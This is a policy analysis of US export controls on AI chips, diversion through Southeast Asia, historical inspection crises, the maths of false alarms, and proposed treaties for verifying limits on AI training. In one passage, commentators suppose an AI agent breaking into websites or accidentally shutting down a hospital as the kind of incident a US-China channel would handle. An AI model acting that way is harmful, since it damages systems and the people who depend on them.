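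The threat of import restrictions is harder to defend. Refusing to sell more chips to a country where they keep disappearing responds directly to the problem, while restricting its furniture or clothing exports would punish businesses that have never handled an AI server. The fairness of the threat would also depend on what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore prosecutes people who lie about servers but won't enforce American export law, and a hostile official in Washington could describe that as tolerance. Publishing a test in advance, such as repeated refusals to allow a check, would make the threat fairer and give governments a clearer reason to cooperate.

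American controls are also starting to shape other countries' laws. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import, but only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). So a change to the American control list could change what a Malaysian company has to report to its own government. Limiting the rule to controlled chips spares operators from declaring ordinary graphics cards, and the information would help Malaysian inspectors. But Malaysia would have more control over the rule if it set and updated its own performance threshold.

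The complaint about unequal treatment concerns companies as well as countries. A Brazilian cloud provider needs a licence for its chips, while a local subsidiary of Amazon or Microsoft needs only a supplier that files monthly reports. ABES, a Brazilian software association with about 2,000 members, says this could create unequal competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). The United States has a practical reason for the distinction, because it can search an American parent company's offices and prosecute its executives. But being based in the United States doesn't guarantee honesty, and several of the people accused of smuggling chips worked in California. BIS could let foreign operators earn the same exemption by reporting serial numbers and accepting surprise visits.

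The choice of countries is also uneven. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* cites Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore and says most reported cases in the last two years passed through Southeast Asia. Brazil is on the list although it is far from the routes prosecutors have described, while India and Vietnam, which were on the routes C4ADS traced, are not. The Commerce Department may have unpublished evidence about Brazil, but until it publishes that evidence, Brazil has the strongest case of the listed countries for asking why it was included.

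### The investment at risk

Investors reacted before anyone knew how BIS would apply the rule. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell nearly 20% on 17 November, and YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, lost almost 10%. In Singapore, banks stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a cloud company that planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*.

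Aolani's loss is close to what the rule was meant to achieve, since Washington wants to stop large Chinese companies from renting these chips without a licence. The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) calls Indonesia collateral damage, a term that better fits an operator with no Chinese customers. An investment category made up largely of data centres brought Indonesia about $10.7 billion between January and September, nearly 13% of all investment. That is the most the country could lose from this source, but most of it is probably not at risk, because many data centres don't need advanced AI chips.

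Some of the harm comes from poor preparation. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90-day deadline was running, which caused "sheer chaos in the region", according to Azernews' *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*. BIS could reduce the damage without weakening the control by publishing an application form and a target time for decisions, since a bank can plan more easily for a three-month wait than for one of unknown length.

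The effects also vary between companies in the same country. 聯合新聞網's *美國收緊AI晶片管制* reports two views from a Bangkok conference. A manager at a Chinese engineering company said some potential customers had paused their projects, while the head of a Japanese-owned data-centre business expected no direct effect on the Thai industry. The manager also said Chinese customers had driven much of the industry's recent growth, which may explain why he was more worried.

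### What the governments have agreed

Singapore and the United States have come closest to a settlement. On 17 November, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official who heads BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements that would give Singapore users "trusted access" to American technology, according to HeadTopics. A week later, Wong said the two countries were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". He warned that this is complicated because Singapore lacks full information about where the chips end up, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

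Such a mechanism could satisfy both governments, because American officers would get faster access to sites while Singapore would still decide when they could enter and would punish only breaches of its own law. The two sides have not published any terms. They would have to agree on how much notice BIS must give, whether it may copy customer records, and what it must tell the Singapore police afterwards.

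The other four countries are at an earlier stage. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that his government was in talks with the United States and expected to find common ground, according to The Straits Times. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports that Indonesia has offered a "technical dialogue". An Indonesian researcher quoted there suggests that the government first examine its own import data to find out how many AI chips have arrived and which data centres run them. Indonesia could start this without American officials' permission, and the results would give it something specific to show them.

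The United States could easily make a similar offer. Malaysia has asked for a list of chip buyers, and Singapore wants help tracing Megaspeed's servers. BIS will learn the names of most buyers from suppliers' monthly reports and licence applications. It could give each government the entries for its own territory, except where sharing them might alert a suspect. For example, a Malaysian officer who knew that 200 servers had arrived in Johor in March could ask to see them in April.

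## How an inspection can turn into an international crisis

Companies have lost money in these disputes and governments have lost some goodwill, but none has involved force. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a ship boarding, an armed seizure or the detention of an inspector over AI hardware. Malaysian customs took the 102 servers from airport warehouses, where it had clear authority to search.

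The person who came closest to being detained was the head of an inspected company. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed together in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to a US government statement summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Megaspeed had agreed to the check voluntarily. Singapore police questioned Huang the same day and took her passport, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026), a partisan account that draws on CBS News. They took it because she lived abroad and they wanted her available for their own investigation. They returned it eight months later without charging her, but banned her from coming back. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The police had a reasonable purpose, but executives elsewhere may now hesitate to agree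 to BIS checks if local police might come too.

China could also stop inspectors from leaving the country. In July 2025 the US State Department confirmed that China had barred an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving for more than three months. He had reportedly failed to declare his government job on his visa application (TRT World, *US arrest two Chinese nationals over AI chip exports*). The case has no known connection to chips, but his office, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. A BIS officer who visited a Chinese data centre on the wrong visa could be barred from leaving too.

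For how a search can become a crisis between governments, the best evidence comes from older inspections of chemicals and weapons.

### The *Yinhe*, 1993

In July 1993 the United States told China that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship heading for the Gulf, was carrying two ingredients of chemical weapons to Iran. China investigated and replied that neither was aboard. American warships and aircraft followed the ship anyway, and Washington urged Gulf governments not to let it dock, so it waited at sea for about three weeks.

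The argument became public in early August, when Chinese officials complained that the US Navy was harassing the ship and American officials maintained that the chemicals were on it. The American officials had now staked their government's reputation on the contents of containers that nobody had opened. They could have backed down more easily if they had instead asked for a search because the evidence was worrying.

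The two governments eventually agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials searched more than 600 containers with American experts and Chinese representatives present, and found neither chemical. All three countries signed the report on 4 September. China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused both, saying it had acted in good faith on information from several sources, all of which had turned out wrong.

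The search cleared the ship, but Chinese media still bring up the grievance more than 30 years later. China could also cite the incident in response to later American accusations. The same could happen with AI chips if officials announced that a Chinese aircraft was carrying smuggled H200s and customs officers then found only ordinary graphics cards.

### The *So San*, 2002

An inspection can cause a dispute even when the suspicion about the cargo is correct. In December 2002, about 600 miles off Yemen, a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, a freighter that American intelligence had tracked from North Korea. The ship flew no flag, which gave the Spanish navy grounds to board it without another state's consent. After the captain ignored warning shots, Spanish special forces landed on the deck from a helicopter and found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement.

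Yemen then announced that it had bought the missiles and wanted them. International law did not prohibit North Korea from selling them or Yemen from buying them. The White House concluded that it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to keep the cargo. Two days after the boarding, it let the missiles continue to Yemen.

The mistake was ordering an armed boarding before deciding what to do if the suspicion proved correct. Spain had risked its sailors' lives for a cargo that reached its buyer anyway, and the United States had offended Yemen, which was helping the Americans against al-Qaeda. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. The initiative led to the boarding agreements with Liberia and Panama, but those agreements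 do not cover ordinary commercial goods.

A navy that stopped a ship carrying AI servers would therefore be in a similar position. Suppose it found 100 servers on their way from Malaysia to Hong Kong, as an informer had described. The sale might break American export rules, but those rules do not give a foreign navy the right to confiscate the servers on the high seas. If the flag state and the buyer's government both objected, the navy would probably have to return the servers.

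#### The ship from China in 2025

More recently, in November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized cargo headed from China to Iran, according to *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025). US officials said the cargo had both civilian and military uses and was going to companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. The Americans destroyed the cargo. The team boarded the ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and later let it proceed, according to *US forces raided ship headed to Iran from China in Indian Ocean* (Geo News).

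The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) adds that the goods reportedly included spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make guided missiles more accurate. Like AI chips, these products also have ordinary uses in factories and laboratories.

The legal position differed from the *So San* case because UN sanctions on Iran had returned two months earlier. These sanctions allow states to seize and dispose of banned military goods, although China disputes that they are back in force. No UN sanctions cover the sale of AI chips to China.

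The public learned of the raid only about a month later, so neither government had much reason to take a firm position while the ship was stopped. But destroying the cargo also destroyed the best evidence of what it was. If American forces sank a crate of servers and China said it had contained medical computers, nobody could check the serial numbers to settle the dispute.

### The inspectors in Iraq, 1991–1998

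After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It created a commission, UNSCOM, to check compliance alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first serious confrontation came in September 1991, when Iraqi forces surrounded 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme. Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq let them leave with the papers.

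UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed people and equipment from governments. When it became clear that Iraq was moving material ahead of inspectors' visits, the commission began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out where the material was going. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system, without telling the commission, and used it to spy on the Iraqi military.

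Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years. In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, who returned after Russia negotiated a compromise. A year later Iraq stopped cooperating altogether, then resumed under the threat of air strikes. In December 1998 the commission's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq still was not cooperating fully. The inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

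Iraq was obstructing the inspectors, so spying was not the only cause of the breakdown and was partly an excuse for it. But the excuse was believable because the inspectors' access had been used for a purpose the Security Council had not approved. The breakdown kept inspectors out of Iraq for almost four years, and other governments had to rely more on defectors and guesswork about its weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The commission that replaced UNSCOM put its inspectors on the UN payroll to make them less dependent on their home governments.

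Inspecting a data centre offers a similar temptation, because a laptop plugged into a server to read its serial number could also copy other data. China already suspected the H20 of containing hidden controls, and one proven case of an inspector copying a customer's model would be enough to make China's refusals look reasonable to other governments. BIS could reduce the danger by letting the host country examine the inspectors' equipment beforehand and keep a copy of everything they take away.

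### How often an alarm is wrong

The American officials who accused the *Yinhe* were confident and mistaken. Even a very accurate test would regularly produce that result if diversion is rare. Suppose a test flags 95% of diverted shipments and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If *d* is the share of all shipments that someone has diverted, then:

share of alarms that are true = 0.95*d* ÷ (0.95*d* + 0.05(1 − *d*))

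If one in 1,000 shipments is diverted, then 100,000 shipments include 100 diverted ones. The test flags 95 of these, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 shipments that were not diverted. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. The last column of the table shows the result if a second, independent test of the same accuracy also raises an alarm.

| Shipments diverted | True alarms per 100,000 shipments | False alarms per 100,000 shipments | Share of alarms that are true | Share that are true if a second test agrees |
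|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 78% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 98% |

If a test correctly classifies 95% of diverted shipments and 95% of legitimate ones, and one shipment in 20 is diverted, half of its alarms are true. An official who hears that the test is "95% accurate" may assume that an alarm is 95% likely to be right, but that would be true only if half of all shipments were diverted. Nobody knows the real diversion rate for AI servers, and it must vary a great deal between an established cloud company and a month-old reseller with no data centre.

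How strongly to respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At a diversion rate of one in 1,000, about one alarm in 54 is true. By the earlier break-even figures for 30 servers, that is enough to justify a one-day search, which requires at least one alarm in 700 to be true, but not a three-week detention, which requires one in 33. A public accusation against another government probably requires a much higher chance that the alarm is true, because the damage is harder to repair than that of a late delivery.

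### Safeguards

A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The Americans had several sources on the *Yinhe*, and agreement among them may have made officials overconfident. If two informers saw the same false packing list, the second adds almost nothing. A location check on the chips would be much more independent. If an informer says a server has gone to Shenzhen, but its chips respond to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, BIS can drop the matter the same day without telling anyone.

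If BIS is still suspicious, it should tell the other government privately before accusing anyone in public. An official who finds smuggled servers after a private request can take credit for the discovery, without having to admit that a rival's public accusation was right. Someone in that government might warn the smuggler, but BIS can reduce this risk by waiting to give notice until the crates are somewhere they cannot easily leave, such as a customs warehouse in Kuala Lumpur.

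Private notice was not enough in 1993, however. The United States told China first but did not believe China's answer. A notice should therefore propose a way to check the answer, including who will open the crates, where, and by what date.

The search at Dammam is a good model for inspecting a disputed shipment. The Saudis had physical control of the ship, and the accuser and the accused could both watch, so neither could easily reject the result. For AI servers, customs officers in the transit state could take control of the shipment while American and Chinese officials compared the serial numbers with a list fixed in advance. An accuser that wants to protect its informer can hand over the serial numbers without saying how it got them.

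A joint search also needs a signed list of the chips examined. Such a list would have settled much of the later argument about the June 2025 check at Megaspeed. Both governments could keep the rest of the file secret.

Governments also need to start cooperating before the visit. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, months before Singapore's investigators learned of it. If friendly governments can investigate the same company for months without coordinating, rivals are likely to do worse during a dispute.

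A government would be more cautious about detaining shipments if it had to compensate owners for its mistakes. Suppose one shipment in 1,000 was diverted, and the government that asked for a three-week detention of 30 servers had to pay the owner's lost rent, about $363,000, each time it detained a shipment wrongly. If it detained every shipment that a single test flagged, it would pay about $19 million for each diverted shipment it stopped, more than the $12.1 million the hardware was worth. If it detained only shipments that a second test also flagged, it would pay about $1 million for each one it stopped.

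A government can pay for a delay without admitting fault. The United States might have found it easier to pay the *Yinhe*'s owner under a standing rule than to apologise to China, and a payment would have removed at least one of China's complaints. Smugglers could try to profit by making honest shipments look suspicious, so the rule should cover only proven losses and exclude owners who filed false papers.

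### The US–China incident channel

All of this is easier if officials already know whom to call. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It also does not give a starting date or specify what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

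The AI incident channel planned by the US and China seems to be meant for dangerous behaviour by AI systems, rather than for disputes over shipments, such as a crate of servers in Kuala Lumpur. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers another example, an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

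Triolo also says that before the channel could work, each government would need a law or system that made its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Serial numbers that came from an informer would need the same protection.

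By 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they would be (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

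| What a disputed inspection needs | What the channel offers so far |
|---|---|
| Private notice | A possible route, if both governments agree that a disputed shipment counts as an incident |
| A second source | No announced exchange of evidence about shipments |
| Joint or neutral inspection | No announced provision |
| Compensation for delay | No announced provision |
| A contact who will answer | An agreement in principle, with no announced starting date or staff |

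Only the first and last of these are realistic aims for a hotline. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so the Trump administration would probably resist turning the hotline into an inspection body. China may also prefer to keep chips out of the hotline's remit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for closer communication on the safety risks of AI, but it treats the new American chip rules as a source of friction in trade.

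A communication channel also fails if one side refuses to use it. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though their armed forces already had ways to talk. Refusing contact is an easy way to show anger, and a government that believes someone has seized its property illegally will be very angry.

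The officials at BIS and China's commerce ministry who already arrange end-use visits would be a more practical first contact for disputed chip shipments. They know the export papers, and a call between them attracts little attention. They could agree to answer urgent questions about a shipment within a day, and use the incident channel only if a warship or an arrest made the matter too serious for them to handle. They would also have to involve the transit state, which belongs to neither arrangement but may be holding the crates. Naming these officials would be a small enough step for Trump and Xi to take at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

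## Writing inspections into an international agreement

When BIS inspects a data centre in Johor, the United States writes the rules and Malaysia decides whether to let the officer in. A treaty would bind every member to admit inspectors, so countries would not have to negotiate each visit. In return, the United States would have to admit inspectors to American data centres, perhaps including inspectors from China.

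The inspectors would also need different records. BIS can start from its export filings, but a treaty would have to cover chips that never crossed a border, such as Nvidia's chips in Texas and Huawei's in China. Members would probably care less about who bought a chip than about what it computes, because most proposals use inspections to enforce limits on AI development. Avellar and Grunewald think that their export checks could help monitor such an agreement and that export control is a good place to test them first.

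### The nuclear and chemical rules

The best-tested models for an agreement on chip inspections are the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection.

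| Rule | Nuclear (IAEA) | Chemical (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals |
| Who employs the inspectors | The agency; a state can reject individuals | The organisation; a state can reject individuals in advance |
| Notice of a routine inspection | 24 hours where there is plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere; some visits without notice | 48 hours at higher-risk civilian plants, 120 hours at others |
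| Notice of an inspection on suspicion | As soon as possible after consulting the state | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site |
| Record of inspections on suspicion | Romania requested one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 | None |
| Who judges a violation | A board of 35 governments | The member governments |
| What can follow | A report to the UN Security Council | Loss of rights, recommended sanctions, or referral to the UN |

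The IAEA and the OPCW have achieved routine inspection on a large scale. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic. Both agencies give less notice where the danger is greater, and an AI treaty could easily copy this. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips might get 24 hours' notice and a small university cluster five days.

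Inspections prompted by suspicion have a much weaker record. In 1992 the IAEA's samples did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. The agency asked to see two waste sites identified through intelligence. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The chemical rules look stronger because any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no government has ever demanded one. The accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a similar demand in return. The unused right may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well such an inspection would work if the inspected government tried to obstruct it.

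### Why the IAEA missed Iraq's programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and accounted for all the declared reactor fuel. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

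The agency could in theory have asked for a special inspection of those buildings. But it had never used that power at an undeclared place and had little intelligence about where to look. Its inspectors measured the declared fuel correctly, but Iraq's secret programme used other material in other rooms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) changed its methods after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1992 its board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places. It also asked states to hand over the design of a new facility when they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors began to use satellite images and governments' intelligence, and to check dust for traces of uranium. The Additional Protocol of 1997 required states that joined it to declare much more, including some research and the manufacture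 of enrichment equipment. It lets inspectors visit more places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

The two-hour rule would suit data centres well, since an inspector who had finished in one hall could ask to see the building next door. Dust samples would not help, because removing a server leaves no radioactive trace. The power supply and cooling pipes are much harder to remove than the servers.

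### Secrets, judges and penalties

A state can protect its secrets during a chemical challenge inspection by covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors pick only a random sample of rooms. These measures work in a chemical plant because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but in a data centre inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. An AI treaty therefore needs a way to show that a computation obeys the rules without revealing the model or its training data.

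The United States would worry about this too. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress attached the same exceptions to an AI treaty, China would presumably want them too.

Who employs the inspectors affects who believes their findings. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's missile sites, which suited two rivals that trusted nobody else. Other countries had to take their word for what they found. Inspectors who work for an international body are more credible to outsiders, but they depend on governments for tips about hidden sites.

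In both the nuclear and chemical systems, inspectors report facts and governments decide whether those facts amount to a violation. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Neither organisation can force a state to comply, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto Security Council action.

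### A draft treaty for AI chips

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks artificial superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Of the three main proposals, it has the most detailed inspection plan.

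The United States and China would lead the draft agreement. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Because good chip records may not already exist, each state would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until someone certified its destruction, so a state could not remove a chip just by reporting it broken.

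A new technical body would coordinate the inspections and share everything it learned with the United States and China. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and either side could refuse permission for the run. Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, might take part without being a member, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

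A member that suspected a violation could ask for a challenge inspection, and the inspected state would have 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The weak point is that the executive council must approve inspections by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services as a second source of assurance, but when satellite images raise a suspicion, they often can't confirm it or rule it out. Taking away the inspected state's vote would stop it from blocking inspections, and the limit of 20 would still prevent harassment.

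The draft also gives an accused state little time to respond before it could face penalties. The state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council found a violation, it could demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could also take "protective actions" on credible evidence of a serious breach, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The council would review each action, but the review could come after the action had been taken.

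The paper argues that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. It also makes a false alarm far more dangerous, so a treaty that permits strikes should at least require a completed inspection first, unless the accused state refuses one.

### Checking use instead of counting chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on how to confirm what large groups of chips are doing. Their subject is the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating without the others:

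1. Security features in the chip record what it runs.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure quantities such as electricity use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviews give staff a chance to reveal violations by accident.
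6. National intelligence services look for evidence on their own.

The first three layers need years of development before anyone could trust them against a capable government. They could also require up to two million sensors, if one were attached to each of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024. Using one sensor per rack of 32 chips would cut this to about 62,500, but the measurements would be less precise. The last three layers are available sooner, and they work better when more people know about the cheating. Google's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254 contributors, and it would be hard to keep all of them quiet, though automation could reduce the number of people involved.

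Baker and colleagues leave open whether a government or an independent body should carry out inspections. They consider a chip registry helpful but not strictly necessary, because inspectors could also trace chips through their chain of custody. They treat visits to suspected secret data centres, and tamper-evident cameras in known ones, only as supplements. A government could evade visits by building a data centre underwater or spreading the work over many small sites, and cameras cover only the places where they are installed.

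The paper's low ranking of visits makes more sense for an international agreement than for export control, where counting the servers is most of the job. Unlike a company in Johor, a government can control the police and the electricity grid. Visits still deserve a more central place than the paper gives them, because when a whistleblower names a building, someone has to go and inspect it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a looser arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect the great powers to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, while cooperating to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Tamper-evident cameras and inspections would confirm that declared chips were still in their data centres. National governments would do most of this work through export controls. The plan depends heavily on good records, because a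 camera can show that a rack is full but not whether other servers went elsewhere. Governments would therefore have to monitor shipments and inventories, and check that obsolete chips were out of use.

### Moving 1,000 servers before the inspectors arrive

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 12 hours' notice for some inspections and five days' notice for others. Suppose a government is hiding 1,000 AI servers, each with eight H100s, and two technicians with a lift need half an hour to disconnect a server and remove it from its rack. The half-hour is an assumption, since there seems to be no published trial.

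hours needed = 1,000 servers × 0.5 hours ÷ number of two-person teams

| Two-person teams working at once | Time to remove all 1,000 | Removed in 12 hours | Removed in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 hours | 120 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50 hours | 240 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 25 hours | 480 | 1,000 |
| 42 | 12 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With five days' notice, ten people working at a time could clear the hall with almost a day to spare. With 12 hours' notice, the government would need 84 people working at a time. It could find them, but it would have to tell many more people the secret or keep a large crew on standby all year.

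Five days would also be long enough to finish a banned training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The hidden hall has 500 times as many chips, so it would need about 35 hours. Ten teams could then remove the servers in 50 hours, finishing about 35 hours before the inspectors arrived.

Monitoring the exits may therefore be more useful than shortening the notice. The 1,000 servers weigh 130 kilograms each and would fill about 20 lorries, with 50 in each. In a chemical challenge inspection, the state has up to 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to start recording vehicles leaving the site. Recording might therefore not start until 24 hours after the warning, when ten teams could already have removed 480 servers. The draft treaty for AI chips lets outside officials watch the site and search vehicles during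 the notice period. If those officials were already nearby, its 24-hour rule could be stricter in practice than a 12-hour rule without such searches.

Moving the servers helps an operator only if they are missing from the register, since inspectors would notice that registered ones were gone. Even if the hall were empty, the operator would have to explain its power supply of about 13 megawatts. But an operator needs only minutes to delete records of what the chips were doing, and no practical notice period is short enough to prevent that. Inspectors would need a sealed device that had been recording all along, which is a good argument for Baker and colleagues' taps and sensors.

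### Objections to a chip treaty

#### Chips are small, numerous and useful for many things

The small size of AI chips is a poor reason to reject inspections. The IAEA already inspects for plutonium, and it treats eight kilograms, which would fit in a suitcase, as roughly enough for a bomb. A single AI server weighs 16 times as much and needs a strong electricity supply. Chips also have civilian uses, but inspectors already deal with that problem at reactors and chemical plants.

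How easily chips can be found depends largely on how many are kept together. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues avoid much of this problem by exempting small-scale use.

But small groups of chips are becoming more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, and could move from a site that satellites can detect to one that looks like an ordinary office.

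The draft treaty would ban the research behind this progress. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers, perhaps thousands of them, and a promising idea is much easier to hide than a server. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will hold indefinitely. They would use verification to give governments time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability becomes cheap. This approach is less demanding for inspectors, but it helps only if governments use the time.

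#### Nobody has declared the existing chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and the owners want to keep them hidden. They propose looking for these chips through sales records, electricity use, repair shops and whistleblowers. Governments could also buy chips from people who come forward. Scher and colleagues expect to find the largest clusters on the first day, those above 1,000 H100s by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

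Finding the smallest clusters would take two years according to the paper's timetable, though the paper describes its numbers as guesses. The treaty text requires every state to register these clusters within 120 days. This deadline needs changing, because a government that was honestly searching could be in breach for about 20 months, under an agreement that lets others use force against violators.

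South Africa's case shows that inspectors can reconstruct the history of a secret nuclear weapons program if the government helps. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed two years later that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. It then opened its old production records to the IAEA. Chips should be easier to trace than uranium, because a few factories make most of them and give them serial numbers. But a government that wanted to keep a secret reserve could claim that its missing chips had been smuggled out, scrapped or never delivered. China would also have little reason to register smuggled chips unless the United States promised not to punish the holders, and such a promise would reward people for breaking export controls.

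#### Rivals will not admit inspectors

This objection is largely correct for now. China must approve each American export control visit, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their treaty. They suggest that the United States and China start with voluntary disclosures, then test inspections before either country accepts limits. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to rapid cooperation, and think a serious AI incident might do the same. Such an incident might also make each government more secretive, especially if it suspected the other of causing it.

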